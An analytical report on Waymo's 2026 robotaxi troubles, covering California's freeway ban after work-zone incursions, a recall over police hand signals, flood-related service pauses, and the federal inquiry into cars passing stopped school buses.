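Waymo's statement did not include a starting date for the national halt. The company may have stopped freeway driving everywhere as soon as it received the order on the 11th, or it may have continued in other states until the order was about to become public. The second possibility would make the halt look less like caution, but the public statements do not show which happened.

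### What riders lost

The clearest loss was passenger service between San Francisco and its international airport, which Waymo began in January 2026. Barmann notes that the restriction ended those trips for the second time that year.

Other trips became slower. A 15-mile trip takes about 16 minutes at 55 miles an hour but 45 minutes at 20, a reasonable average for city streets with traffic lights. Passengers in Los Angeles probably notice this most, because Waymo's service area there includes places as far apart as Santa Clarita and Irvine. For long trips across the region, many people will presumably use another service or drive.

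Waymo said it was still providing more than half a million trips a week on surface streets. It did not say how many trips had used freeways before the halt, so there is no good way to estimate how many riders the order affected.

### Is it an imminent hazard if nobody has been hurt?

Waymo's best argument is that none of the 24 incidents, 13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn, in which its cars entered closed freeway areas involved a collision or injury. "Imminent" ordinarily means "about to happen", so this record may suggest that a crash was not imminent.

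Twenty-four incursions without a collision are too few to establish that the risk is low, especially because many happened in clusters and so amount to fewer than 24 independent tests. If each incursion had a 5% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be a 29% chance of no collisions in 24. At the autumn rate of 11 incursions in 40 days, a 5% risk would mean a collision about every ten weeks. The real risk per incursion could be far lower.

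The possible harm also matters, because road workers on foot may have only a line of cones between them and traffic, and they have no reason to expect a car inside the closure. A regulator that waited for an injury before acting would be testing the cars' safety on those workers.

Waymo's planned growth strengthens the state's case. Maxwell cites a Reuters report that the company intends to expand from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months. If the rate per car stayed the same, the larger fleet would have about 55 incidents in 40 days instead of 11.

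A better objection is that the order is too broad. It covers every freeway in California at all hours, although the finding concerns closures, which occupy a small part of the network at any time. The DMV could have set a lower speed limit for the cars, or kept them off freeways only at night, when crews do much of their work. The order's supporters also tend to leave out its risks. Some riders will switch to human drivers, who Waymo claims have far more serious crashes than its cars do. Trips that stay with Waymo will move to streets with more pedestrians and cyclists.

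But a narrower restriction would have required knowing in advance where the danger was. Waymo had already tried to steer its cars away from closures, but they entered three more coned-off lanes within days. A ban on night driving would not have covered daytime roadworks, and debris on I-280 is unpredictable. The hazard finding is reasonable if "imminent" means that another incursion could happen any day and could kill someone, and the repeated failure of Waymo's fixes supports that finding better than any single incident does.

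### Did the state act too late?

The DMV acted six days after the Burlingame incident, but Waymo had been having closed-lane incidents since the start of October, and seven of its cars had entered a Bay Area work zone in May.

In May, Waymo halted freeway driving on its own the day after the seven incursions, so a state order to leave the freeways would have changed little that week. But an order would have let the DMV decide later when the cars could return and what Waymo had to show first.

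According to the June recall report, Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, but MyNewsLA and Barmann date the resumption to late July. The most likely explanation is that Waymo ran the cars without public passengers for the first month. If so, public freeway rides had resumed only about two months before the October incidents began.

The DMV's part in that return is unclear. Groveman referred to "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after the May incidents but did not say who had imposed the restrictions. Barmann takes the phrase to mean Waymo's own suspension and recall, in which case the state left the decision to the company whose cars had failed. If the DMV had set its own conditions, it was satisfied too easily. Either way, the criticism that the state was late applies better to July than to November.

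It is also unclear when the DMV learned of the autumn incidents. If Waymo's count includes the three Burlingame cars, there were five other incidents between 1 October and 6 November. If the DMV knew about those five but did not act until Burlingame, it was slow. If it did not know about them, its reporting rules have a gap, since a car can drive through a work zone without causing a crash or receiving a police notice.

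### The Cruise suspension of 2023

California had suspended a robotaxi company's permits before. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then pulled toward the side of the road with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless-testing permits, effective immediately.

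The DMV restricted the same two kinds of permit for Waymo, but Cruise could no longer operate driverless cars anywhere in California, including on city streets. Cruise's car had seriously injured someone. The DMV also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, saying the company had not at first shown officials the video of the dragging. Cruise disputed that. The DMV made no such accusation against Waymo when it announced the freeway restriction.

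The DMV also had fewer formal options in 2023. That August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, it asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. Under the 2026 rules, the DMV could impose such a limit.

Both companies voluntarily stopped some driving outside California. Cruise paused its driverless service nationwide two days after the suspension, while Waymo halted only its freeway rides. Cruise never resumed driverless rides in California, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo is in a much stronger position because most of its service is still running and it has a specific list of things to prove.

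## The recall over police directing traffic by hand

The freeway restriction left Waymo's driverless cars on city streets, and the company's other recall of 19 November concerns how they respond to police directing traffic at intersections. Police sometimes do this when the lights have failed, a crash has blocked a lane or a stadium is emptying. Rivers reports that Waymo's cars "failed to stay stopped" for officers' hand signals, which suggests that they stopped, then moved again too early.

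Like the closed-lane recall, it covers all 4,488 vehicles, but Waymo had already finished installing the software update on 6 November.

Press reports from November do not give this recall's NHTSA number, and their description of the defect comes mostly from a short statement by Waymo.

### The collision

The recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal, a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but the officer was then "temporarily obstructed". This account and Rivers's wording suggest that the car probably stopped at the officer's signal, something (probably another vehicle) came between them, the car moved off without the officer's permission, and the collision followed.

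Another possibility is that the officer waved the car into the intersection, and the car braked or changed course when it lost sight of the officer halfway across. That would be consistent with Waymo's account but not with a failure to stay stopped.

The reports do not say where or when the collision happened, what the car hit, how much damage it did or whether anyone was hurt. Waymo's statement that there were no injuries covered only the closed-lane incidents. The Machine Record labels its joint entry on the two recalls "No harm", but the entry's summary rules out collisions and injuries only for closed lanes, so the label is not evidence about the intersection collision.

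The news site IJR headlined its report *Waymo Recalls Follow Phoenix Robotaxi Incidents*, which is weak evidence that the collision happened in Phoenix. IJR apparently reused the vehicle count from the June recall, which did follow incidents in Phoenix, and probably took the location from that recall too.

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems since 2021, and it publishes much of what they submit. The collision is probably in that data unless the damage was very slight, but it would be hard to tell apart from Waymo's other crashes without a date or a city.

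### How a car follows a hand signal

Driving software has to complete several steps correctly to stop for an officer's raised palm. Waymo has not published the design of this part of its system, so the steps below describe the task in general.

1. Detect the person. The car's cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and radar have to pick out someone standing in the road, perhaps at night and among other pedestrians. This is the easiest step, because the car has to detect people anyway to avoid hitting them.
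2. Recognise that the person has authority. A uniform, a reflective vest or a position in the middle of the intersection can indicate this, but plenty of people wear reflective vests. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if someone who is not a police officer waves it through a red light. A sensible design would demand less proof for "stop" than for "go", since stopping for an impostor costs a few seconds and obeying one who waves the car through a red light could cause a crash.
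3. Read the gesture. Software can estimate the positions of a person's shoulders, elbows and wrists in each camera image and follow them over time. One image is seldom enough, because an arm halfway through a wave can look like an arm held out to stop traffic. The software also has to work out whom the gesture is for. An officer may be holding back one lane with the left hand while waving on another with the right.
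4. Let the gesture override the traffic light. Drivers must normally obey an officer even when the signal shows the opposite, so a rule that the software follows thousands of times a day has to give way.
5. Keep the instruction in force. "Stop" means "stay stopped until I tell you otherwise", and it applies even after the officer has lowered the arm and turned to face other traffic.

In the collision, the car apparently completed the first four steps. It seems to have obeyed the officer's signal until the officer disappeared from view. If it had misread a raised palm as a wave, it would have driven on while the officer was still in plain view.

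It is hard to tell from outside whether the car followed the officer's directions at all. Suppose it had stopped for a red light while the officer was also signalling it to stop, and the light then turned green while a truck hid the officer. The car would have behaved the same way without recognising the signal. Waymo can check its logs to see which happened, and its statement that the car followed the officer's directions presumably rests on them.

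Engineers can reduce misreadings by training the software on more examples of gestures, in different light and from different angles, but that would do little for a car that recognizes every gesture correctly and discards the result too soon. Engineers usually test gesture recognition by showing the software short clips and counting its correct answers, and software with this fault could still get a perfect score. To find the fault, a test has to hide the officer partway through and check what the car does next.

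### When the officer is out of sight

In a hypothetical case, a robotaxi is waiting to go straight ahead. Its light is green, but an officer near the centre of the intersection has told it to stop so that vehicles from both directions can turn left. A 12-metre bus in the lane to its left begins turning at 3 metres per second, blocking the robotaxi's view of the officer for about four seconds. The bus also hides the oncoming cars turning across the robotaxi's path.

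If the software drops an officer's instruction one second after losing sight of the officer, it has only a green light and an apparently empty road to act on. In the three seconds before the officer reappears, a car accelerating gently at 1.5 metres per second squared travels almost seven metres, far enough to reach the turning traffic.

Having the software keep the instruction for a longer fixed time would be a poor solution. Suppose the officer changes the instruction at random, once every 30 seconds on average. The chance that an instruction is still in force after *t* seconds is then *e*<sup>−*t*/30</sup>. After four seconds it is 88%, so the robotaxi should stay where it is. After a minute it is 14%, so the officer has probably waved the car on. But a 14% chance of driving into cross traffic against an officer's orders is too high, so the car should not move just because time has passed.

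A better rule would release it only on positive evidence, such as a new gesture, a clear view of the officer walking away, or several cars in the same lane moving off normally. The software would have to distinguish between failing to see the officer and confirming that no officer is there, even though the sensors detect nobody in either case.

This rule also has a drawback. If the officer drives away while a truck is blocking the robotaxi's view, the robotaxi may sit at a green light with a queue behind it. It can signal a remote employee for help, but the employee sees the scene through the car's cameras, which the truck also blocks. The employee's main advantage over the car is knowing that an officer hidden behind a truck is still there.

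Losing track of the officer can also cause trouble after the view clears. If the software registers the reappearing officer as a new person, it won't connect that person with the earlier instruction. The officer may have already directed that lane and lowered both arms, in which case the software would detect only someone standing in the road.

The school-bus recall of December 2025 also involved cars that moved again too soon. Waymo wrote that cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus would proceed before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or pulled in its stop arm. The two recalls may well have different causes, because Waymo did not say in that description that the bus was out of view.

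Fixing the fifth step would still leave some of Hogan's harder questions unanswered. One is what a robotaxi should do when police direct it along a detour that leads to a highway where it may not drive. The freeway restriction has made this a practical problem in California. Following the officer's directions could break the conditions of Waymo's permits, while not following them could block the detour. Hogan argues more broadly that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules. The traffic break on Interstate 280 supports this, since the police there gave an order by how they moved their cars.

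### Police tape and emergency scenes

On the evening of Friday 20 November, the day Waymo announced the recalls, one of its cars in Phoenix crossed crime-scene tape into an intersection that police had blocked. Remote support then guided it out (Christiansen, 2026, *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*).

Every recalled car had received the update for hand signals two weeks earlier. But the incident is not good evidence that the update failed, because the recall is about directions from people. This car crossed tape, and Christiansen's summary mentions no officer signalling to it. The freeway halt did not apply to this intersection.

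Tape is difficult for a different reason. It is thin, moves in the wind, and would not damage a car that drove through it. Software that ranks objects mainly by the harm a collision would do may treat tape much like a plastic bag. Waymo's 2025 recall also concerned barriers that a car can easily underrate, but those chains and gates were solid enough to damage it. Police use tape to close off an area without posting an officer at every approach, so a car that follows hand signals perfectly can still drive into a crime scene if it does not treat the tape as an order to stay out.

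Fire departments have complained about robotaxis at emergency scenes for years. In August 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department told state regulators that it had recorded 55 cases of interference so far that year, involving cars from Cruise as well as Waymo. Its chief at the time, Jeanine Nicholson, objected that firefighters had to attend to the cars instead of the emergency. The software and the size of the fleet have changed a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to how often Waymo's cars get in the way now.

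The November recall concerns a car that apparently moved when it should have stayed still, while many of the older complaints were about cars that stopped in the wrong place and remained there. Simply making the cars more cautious could worsen the older problem, because a robotaxi that waits indefinitely for an officer hidden from view may also block a fire engine.

Waymo has responded with both technical measures and training. It gives emergency services a guide to its cars and a telephone line to its staff, and runs sessions on how to deal with a driverless car. It said it had trained more than 25,000 first responders by December 2025. It gave that figure after a large power cut in San Francisco on 20 December, when traffic lights went dark and some of its cars stopped at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes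 send a remote employee a request for confirmation, and that the power cut had caused a surge of these requests.

Training helps officers move a stationary robotaxi or contact the company, but it would probably have done little to prevent the collision behind the recall. According to Waymo, the officer gave a direction and the car followed it. An officer at a busy junction cannot stop trucks from passing in front of them, and cannot easily check that a car has recognised their signal. A human driver might nod or make eye contact, but a stationary robotaxi looks much the same whether it has recognised the signal or is only waiting for the light, so the officer may turn away believing that the lane is under control.

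### A finished fix and an unfinished one

Waymo has finished the software update for the hand-signal recall but has not kept its cars away from intersections where police direct traffic, so safety there depends entirely on whether the update works. Waymo filed a second recall the same day, 19 November, over cars entering closed freeway lanes. That recall has no final software remedy, but the cars cannot enter those lanes while they are off the freeways.

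Waymo can remove freeways from the map, but it could not easily have used the same kind of restriction here, because an officer may step into almost any intersection without notice. It could route its cars around stadiums and planned events, but that would not help with a crash or a sudden power failure.

The evidence behind the recalls also differs. Waymo counted eleven closed-lane incidents in the autumn, none with a collision. For hand signals, the public account describes one collision and gives no figure for other cars that moved off too early. A car that does this without meeting traffic may go unnoticed unless the officer complains or Waymo searches its logs for similar cases, so the number of collisions is a poor measure of how common the fault was.

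A few weeks without another collision would also be poor evidence that the repair worked. If the fault caused one collision in several months, a gap that long would be expected even if the update had changed nothing. Waymo could learn more by replaying recorded encounters with officers in simulation, hiding the officer for different lengths of time and counting how often the car started moving under the old and new software. It may have done this before 6 November, but it has not published any results.

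## Flooded roads and the San Francisco pauses

Waymo's problems with flooded roads began months before the San Francisco pauses. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty robotaxis came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. The car detected the water and slowed down, but still drove in. The current swept it into Salado Creek, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*. The incident led to recall 26E026.

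### Recall 26E026

Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars "may slow but not stop" on higher-speed roads when they detect a flooded lane they may be unable to cross. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

This description places the fault after the car detected the water, because a car that had missed it would have had no reason to slow down. The Next Web reported that the software had no hard-stop condition for water in the car's path. That would explain what happened, but Waymo left the report's cause field blank.

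Slowing down makes sense for a puddle but does little to protect a car in deep water, because the depth needed to float the car is the same however slowly it enters. A Jaguar I-PACE weighs about 2.2 tonnes and covers roughly 9 square metres. If the cabin stayed dry, about 25 centimetres of water above the car's underside would support its whole weight, and the tyres would lose grip well before that.

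On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from higher-speed roads when and where the risk of flooding was elevated. Its Safety Board decided to issue a recall on 24 April, and the company reported the defect on 1 May, the last day allowed. Electrek (2026) counted two flood incidents in San Antonio within two weeks, but Waymo's chronology lists only the one on 20 April.

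The cars still responded to deep water in the same way after the interim remedy, which only changed where they drove. The remedy therefore depended on Waymo knowing in advance which roads were likely to flood.

It is unclear whether Waymo filed a final remedy for flooded roads. On 11 May, NHTSA told the company to describe one in an amended report. Waymo filed such a report for construction zones in July, but no equivalent for flooding has been found. The company may have improved the software since then without attracting notice.

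### Atlanta and the Texas cities

The interim remedy proved inadequate within a month. On Wednesday 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that its videographer Rachael Knudsen was in a Waymo car that got stuck three times, and that a 20-minute commute took two and a half hours.

The robotaxi first tried to pull over for safety and ended up in a flooded church car park. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road near Morehouse College at normal speed, jerked to a stop and stayed there for five to ten minutes before driving out by itself. It got stuck again under a bridge. Knudsen noticed that other cars were getting through more easily in the left lane, but the robotaxi took the right lane, where the water was deeper.

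Knudsen said a customer service agent had reversed the car out of the water twice. Waymo replied that its staff can suggest manoeuvres but cannot drive the cars remotely. In the end, an Uber with a human driver picked Knudsen up.

The incident near Morehouse College does not match the defect Waymo had reported, in which a car slows after detecting the water. This car may have detected the water too late or classified it as shallow. In either case, a fix that only made cars stop for water they had already classified as dangerous would not have helped.

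Waymo said the flooding in Atlanta began before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. The company also uses information other than these advisories, but a late warning is a serious problem for a remedy that relies on weather controls. The remedy was also aimed at higher-speed roads, so it may not have covered all the places where Knudsen's car got stuck.

Waymo told the newspaper that only one car in the city had needed recovery and that "a handful" of others had been delayed. It suspended service there and, on 21 May, in Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The fifth city was San Antonio, where Waymo had stopped carrying passengers in late April. By mid-May the company was driving its cars there again but had not reopened the service, according to TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San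 Antonio Flood Incident* (2026).

By 27 May Waymo had also paused rides in Nashville, though it had already resumed them in some of the six cities. The pauses in Dallas and Houston had ended by August, when Waymo opened its service in both cities to everyone.

The flood pauses overlapped with an unrelated freeway halt in May, as they did in November. FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* covered both the flood pauses and the freeway halt, but only the halt concerned construction zones.

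Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, told TTNews that pausing was the responsible short-term choice. But he did not think a robotaxi service could keep pausing for bad weather indefinitely, because "the world also needs to function in inclement weather". He expected Waymo to need more data from wet roads and probably a lot of supervised driving.

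### Why standing water is hard to judge

On a flooded road, a car has to detect the water, estimate its depth and decide whether to cross. *Waymo's self-driving cars are getting stuck in floods* (The Star, 2026) identified depth as the difficulty for Waymo's software. Waymo does not explain in its recall report how its cars estimate depth, but the physics makes the task hard for any automated driving system.

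Cameras record the surface of the water. A thin film on asphalt and a pool half a metre deep can both reflect the sky, and muddy water hides the road underneath.

Lidar works well on dry asphalt because the rough surface scatters some of each laser pulse back to the sensor. Flat water reflects light more like a mirror. A pulse from a sensor two metres above the road hits water 30 metres ahead at an angle of only about 4 degrees, and most of its light bounces away from the car. The lidar may then record a blank patch, or a false image of a building that appears to lie below the road. Radar cannot measure the water's depth either, because its waves also bounce off flat water and hardly penetrate it. Heavy rain and spray add noise.

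A detailed map can help a car estimate how deep floodwater is. Still water is level, so a car that can locate the edge of a pool can work out the elevation of its surface. If the edge meets the road at an elevation of 12.0 metres and the lowest point of the road is at 11.6, the water there is 40 centimetres deep. This works only if the map is accurate and the road is intact. The Miami Herald notes that even shallow-looking water can hide washed-out pavement, stalled vehicles or a fast current.

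Other vehicles provide another clue. Water halfway up a van's wheels gives a rough depth, and a steady flow of ordinary cars suggests that a lane is passable. Knudsen relied on this kind of evidence under the bridge. But human drivers misjudge floods too, so a robotaxi that followed the car in front could end up in deep water.

A cautious car stops far more often when it is uncertain about water depth. Suppose a car can safely cross 20 centimetres of water, and its depth estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 8 centimetres. To keep the chance of entering deeper water to 1%, it has to stop whenever its estimate is above 1.4 centimetres (20 − 2.33 × 8), so it would stop for ordinary puddles. If engineers reduced the standard deviation to 3 centimetres, the car could cross water it estimated to be up to 13 centimetres deep at the same level of risk.

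### The first pause, 18 November

The best-documented problem in San Francisco was a Waymo car that stopped at floodwater on Oak Street. On the morning of Wednesday 18 November, a line of heavy storms crossed the Bay Area, and water came out of manholes on Oak Street beside the Panhandle, a long strip of park. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the car halted in front of the water at Cole Street at about 10:20 a.m. and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Julia Daniel, who filmed it, asked Waymo, "What is your plan here?" and complained that the car was in the shallowest of the flooded lanes.

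At about the same time, Edward Frazer, a passenger in a different Waymo car, posted that a trip from North Beach to Mission Bay had already taken an hour and a half. The car had pulled over more than ten times, and Frazer could no longer reach Waymo's support staff.

Nobody has published a full count of the stalled cars. The Machine Record names two locations, one at Oak and Cole and the other at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. Barmann cites a local television report of more than one stalled Waymo on Oak Street alone, and Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, wrote that "several" had caused traffic jams. The local accounts mention blocked cars but not blocked buses or trains.

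Human drivers also had trouble with the flooding. At about 10:35, firefighters rescued two people from cars in floodwater at Alemany and Bayshore boulevards, and the water reached about three feet in part of the Mission District. Driving into water that deep could have endangered a car's passengers, which would have been worse than the nuisance caused by a car that stopped too early on Oak Street.

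Waymo told riders shortly after 11 a.m. that it had paused service. The pause covered San Francisco, the Peninsula and the South Bay, according to Focal News. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides* (2026) reported that rides resumed on Thursday, so the pause lasted between about 13 and 37 hours. The pause was unrelated to the two recalls Waymo filed that Thursday.

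Waymo said it had tracked the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road before pausing service. But if Frazer's account is right, that trip began at about 8:50, more than two hours before the pause. Waymo could have used such a ride as an early warning, since a car repeatedly pulling over for floods is a sign that the streets are not fit for the service.

The stop on Oak Street was nearly the opposite of the San Antonio failure. It doesn't show that Waymo had fixed the recalled defect, because the recall concerned higher-speed roads and the cars may always have been more likely to stop on city streets. The car at Bayshore and Industrial is harder to classify, because The Machine Record calls it "disabled" without explaining whether it had entered the water.

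### When a whole fleet stops

Stopping before deep water protects the passenger, but where the car stops also matters. It can turn off at the last side street before the water and leave the road clear. If it drives to the water's edge instead, traffic closes up behind it and it may have no room to reverse. It then has to either determine with confidence that the lane is passable or get help from somebody else.

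Human drivers can make the same mistake, but at a flooded corner some will turn around early, some will drive through and a few will get stuck. Robotaxis share software, so water that stops one will probably stop the next. Waymo can counter this by redirecting the other cars once the first one stops, which separate human drivers can't do as quickly. The report of several cars on Oak Street suggests that Waymo did not redirect them in time, unless they all arrived together.

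When many cars stop at once, their requests for help also reach remote staff at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each send a request every two hours, and 40 employees take two minutes to answer each one. The staff can handle 1,200 requests an hour and receive only 500, so the cars seldom wait. If a storm raises the rate to two requests per car per hour, the staff receive 2,000 an hour and the queue grows by 800 an hour. After one hour, a new request waits 40 minutes for an answer. Another 40 employees would prevent the backlog, but most of them would have nothing to do on a dry day.

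These numbers are invented, but Waymo had a real backlog of this kind during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. The power cut affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Most of the cars' decisions at those signals presumably caused no trouble. But their requests for confirmation from remote staff became backlogged, which left some cars waiting in traffic. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

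Waymo paused service during the power cut and had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. It also promised to give the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark intersections "more decisively".

Flooding is harder to handle than a power outage. In an outage, a car can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the utility company knows roughly where the power is off. There is no comparable rule for crossing water of unknown depth, and a blocked drain can flood a street before anyone reports it. Making the cars quicker to proceed could reduce traffic jams but send more cars into deep water.

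Frazer's failure to reach support resembles the December backlog but does not prove that the backlog recurred. Frazer was a passenger trying to contact customer service, while the December requests came from the cars, and the two kinds of request may go to different teams.

### The second pause, 23 November

Waymo paused service before the next storm. On the evening of Sunday 22 November, Mayor Daniel Lurie announced in a video that the pause would begin at 4 a.m. on Monday. Leib quotes the company's reasons as "severe atmospheric river forecasts, historic King Tides, and public safety advisories". An atmospheric river is a long, narrow band of very moist air that can bring days of heavy rain. King tides are the highest tides of the year, and make flooding worse because storm drains empty slowly, or not at all, when the bay is high.

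Reports differ on how much of the service stopped. St. Clair, Barmann and Newsradio 600 KOGO describe a pause in San Francisco, while Leib, citing the company, describes one across the Bay Area. Leib's account is probably right, because Waymo knew which areas it was closing, and reporters working from Lurie's video would naturally have written about San Francisco.

Pausing on Monday was cautious, since forecasters expected the heavy rain to begin on Tuesday and the king tides to peak on Tuesday and Wednesday. Lurie advised residents to use Monday for errands and holiday travel, and some of them might have made those trips by robotaxi. There was still a case for stopping on Monday because forecasters expected some tidal flooding to start that day, and an early pause gave Waymo time to bring its cars in from streets that might flood.

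Waymo had also paused service in San Francisco on Christmas Day 2025 after an early-morning flash flood warning, as KTVU reported in *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. Pausing after a warning is better than waiting until a street is blocked, but a warning can come too late, as it did in Atlanta. Pausing based on a forecast gives the most time, but it means cancelling rides on some days when the streets never flood.

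Neither Lurie nor Waymo gave an end date, and it is unclear when rides resumed. It is therefore impossible to say how much the early stop reduced service, or whether Waymo kept its cars off the road longer than the weather required.

### What the mayor could and could not do

Mayor Lurie spoke as if he were making a request, saying "We have been in conversations with Waymo" and "We appreciate their decision." The city could act alone on other matters, such as parking enforcement, which it suspended from Monday to Wednesday, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts San Francisco Robotaxi Service as Powerful Storms, King Tides Approach* (2026). But it could not suspend a robotaxi permit because it had not issued one.

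California's new rules let officials order a company to move its cars out of an area in an emergency. That is useful for one flooded block but a poor substitute for the power to close a service the day before a storm. The California DMV had used a much stronger power less than two weeks earlier, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, which it could do without the company's consent.

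Lurie still had influence. Waymo was trying to persuade state officials to let it back onto freeways, and videos of its cars blocking flooded streets were only a few days old. Refusing the mayor's request and then stranding passengers in a storm would have badly hurt the company. Waymo also had its own reasons to stop, including the risk of losing cars to the water. It apparently paused service well beyond the city limits, which suggests that it was not acting only on Lurie's request.

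The agreement is weak evidence that voluntary cooperation is enough, because the city and Waymo wanted the same thing that weekend. A harder case would be a storm in which the city wanted the cars off the streets and Waymo thought they could keep driving. Lurie could then complain publicly or appeal to the state, but Waymo would still decide whether to halt the whole service unless a state regulator stepped in.

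## School buses: the federal inquiry into whether an earlier fix worked

In November 2026, NHTSA was also investigating whether an older Waymo fix had worked. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 because some had stopped or slowed for such a bus and then driven past it. Waymo cars again passed stopped school buses after the company installed new software, much as cars again entered closed freeway lanes after the June 2026 remedy.

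### How an update caused the defect

Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. If a car is blocking one, the software moves the car. That makes sense when a city bus is trying to pull out, but when a school bus is letting children off, a car beside it has to stay where it is.

According to Waymo's recall report, this feature did not cause the problem until the software release of 20 August 2025, which reached the fleet broadly in mid-September. That release changed how the ADS predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the ADS sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its arm was still out.

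The same rule about making way can lead a robotaxi to wait or to move, depending on what its software predicts a school bus will do. Suppose the car has stopped facing a bus on a narrow street. If the software predicts that the bus will stay put for the next ten seconds, the car waits because it is not blocking anything. If the software predicts that the bus is about to pull forward, the car moves out of the way.

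Software engineers call this a regression, an update that breaks something that worked before. Regressions are easy to miss in average scores. In an invented example, a new release cuts wrong predictions from 5% to 4% across all road users, but raises them from 1% to 10% for stopped school buses. If only one prediction in 100,000 concerns a stopped school bus, those errors barely affect the average, and the release looks like an improvement.

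A test has to continue after the car stops, as with officers' hand signals, or it will miss a car that starts moving again too soon. Waymo's report does not describe the tests it ran before the August release.

The fix makes staying still for a school bus a higher priority than getting out of another vehicle's way. This is sensible because the car should wait even if the prediction is wrong. But it works only when the software recognises that the bus's lights or arm are active. Waymo made other improvements to its cars' behaviour around school buses in the same release but did not describe them.

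### From the first incident to the recall

The first known case was on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the bus had pulled in its stop arm. Waymo found the case through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation.

Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* gives the same date for the Atlanta incident that prompted the federal inquiry. NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume* describes the car as stopping at first, then driving around the front of the bus and down its left side, close to children getting off. The two accounts may describe the same event, but they differ on whether the car stopped or only slowed to 5 mph.

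NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October. Atlanta's public schools recorded six violations. Videos obtained by the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) show a Waymo car crossing a double yellow line at least three times to get around a bus. In the other cases, the car slowed or stopped briefly and then continued.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October the Field Safety Committee decided to send out a hotfix instead of waiting for the next regular software release. Waymo installed it on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

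A week after the installation ended, the head of NHTSA's defects office wrote to ask Waymo whether it had a suitable fix and, if so, whether it planned to file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company announced the recall three days later.

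### The violations in Austin

The most detailed public record comes from Austin, Texas, where the school district, Austin ISD, has cameras on all 519 of its buses. In a letter dated 20 November 2025, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, the district's lawyers counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the school year began, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

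Five of the 19 came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that software updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates were not working and demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused. It believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

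Those five violations are weak evidence against the fix. Its installation began on 5 November and took until the 17th, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. Waymo's assurance was premature for the same reason.

Later violations are harder to dismiss. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport head, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that another two or three violations followed. Education Week (2026) reported that on 19 December a Waymo car moved through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus. By mid-January the district's total was 24 violations.

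Waymo replied that it had seen "material improvement" since its software updates, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. It also cited a low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians, but that figure does not measure how often its cars pass school buses.

Austin's numbers are too small to show whether the improvement was real. The count rose by five between 20 November and mid-January, a period with about five weeks of school. At the earlier rate, seven or eight violations would have been expected in that time, but there would still have been about a one-in-four chance of five or fewer.

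### Recall query RQ26006

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It announced the query the following Monday. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the opening document, in which NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents". Most of the incidents NHTSA identified in the earlier evaluation came after 17 November 2025, the date on which Waymo said every affected car had the remedy.

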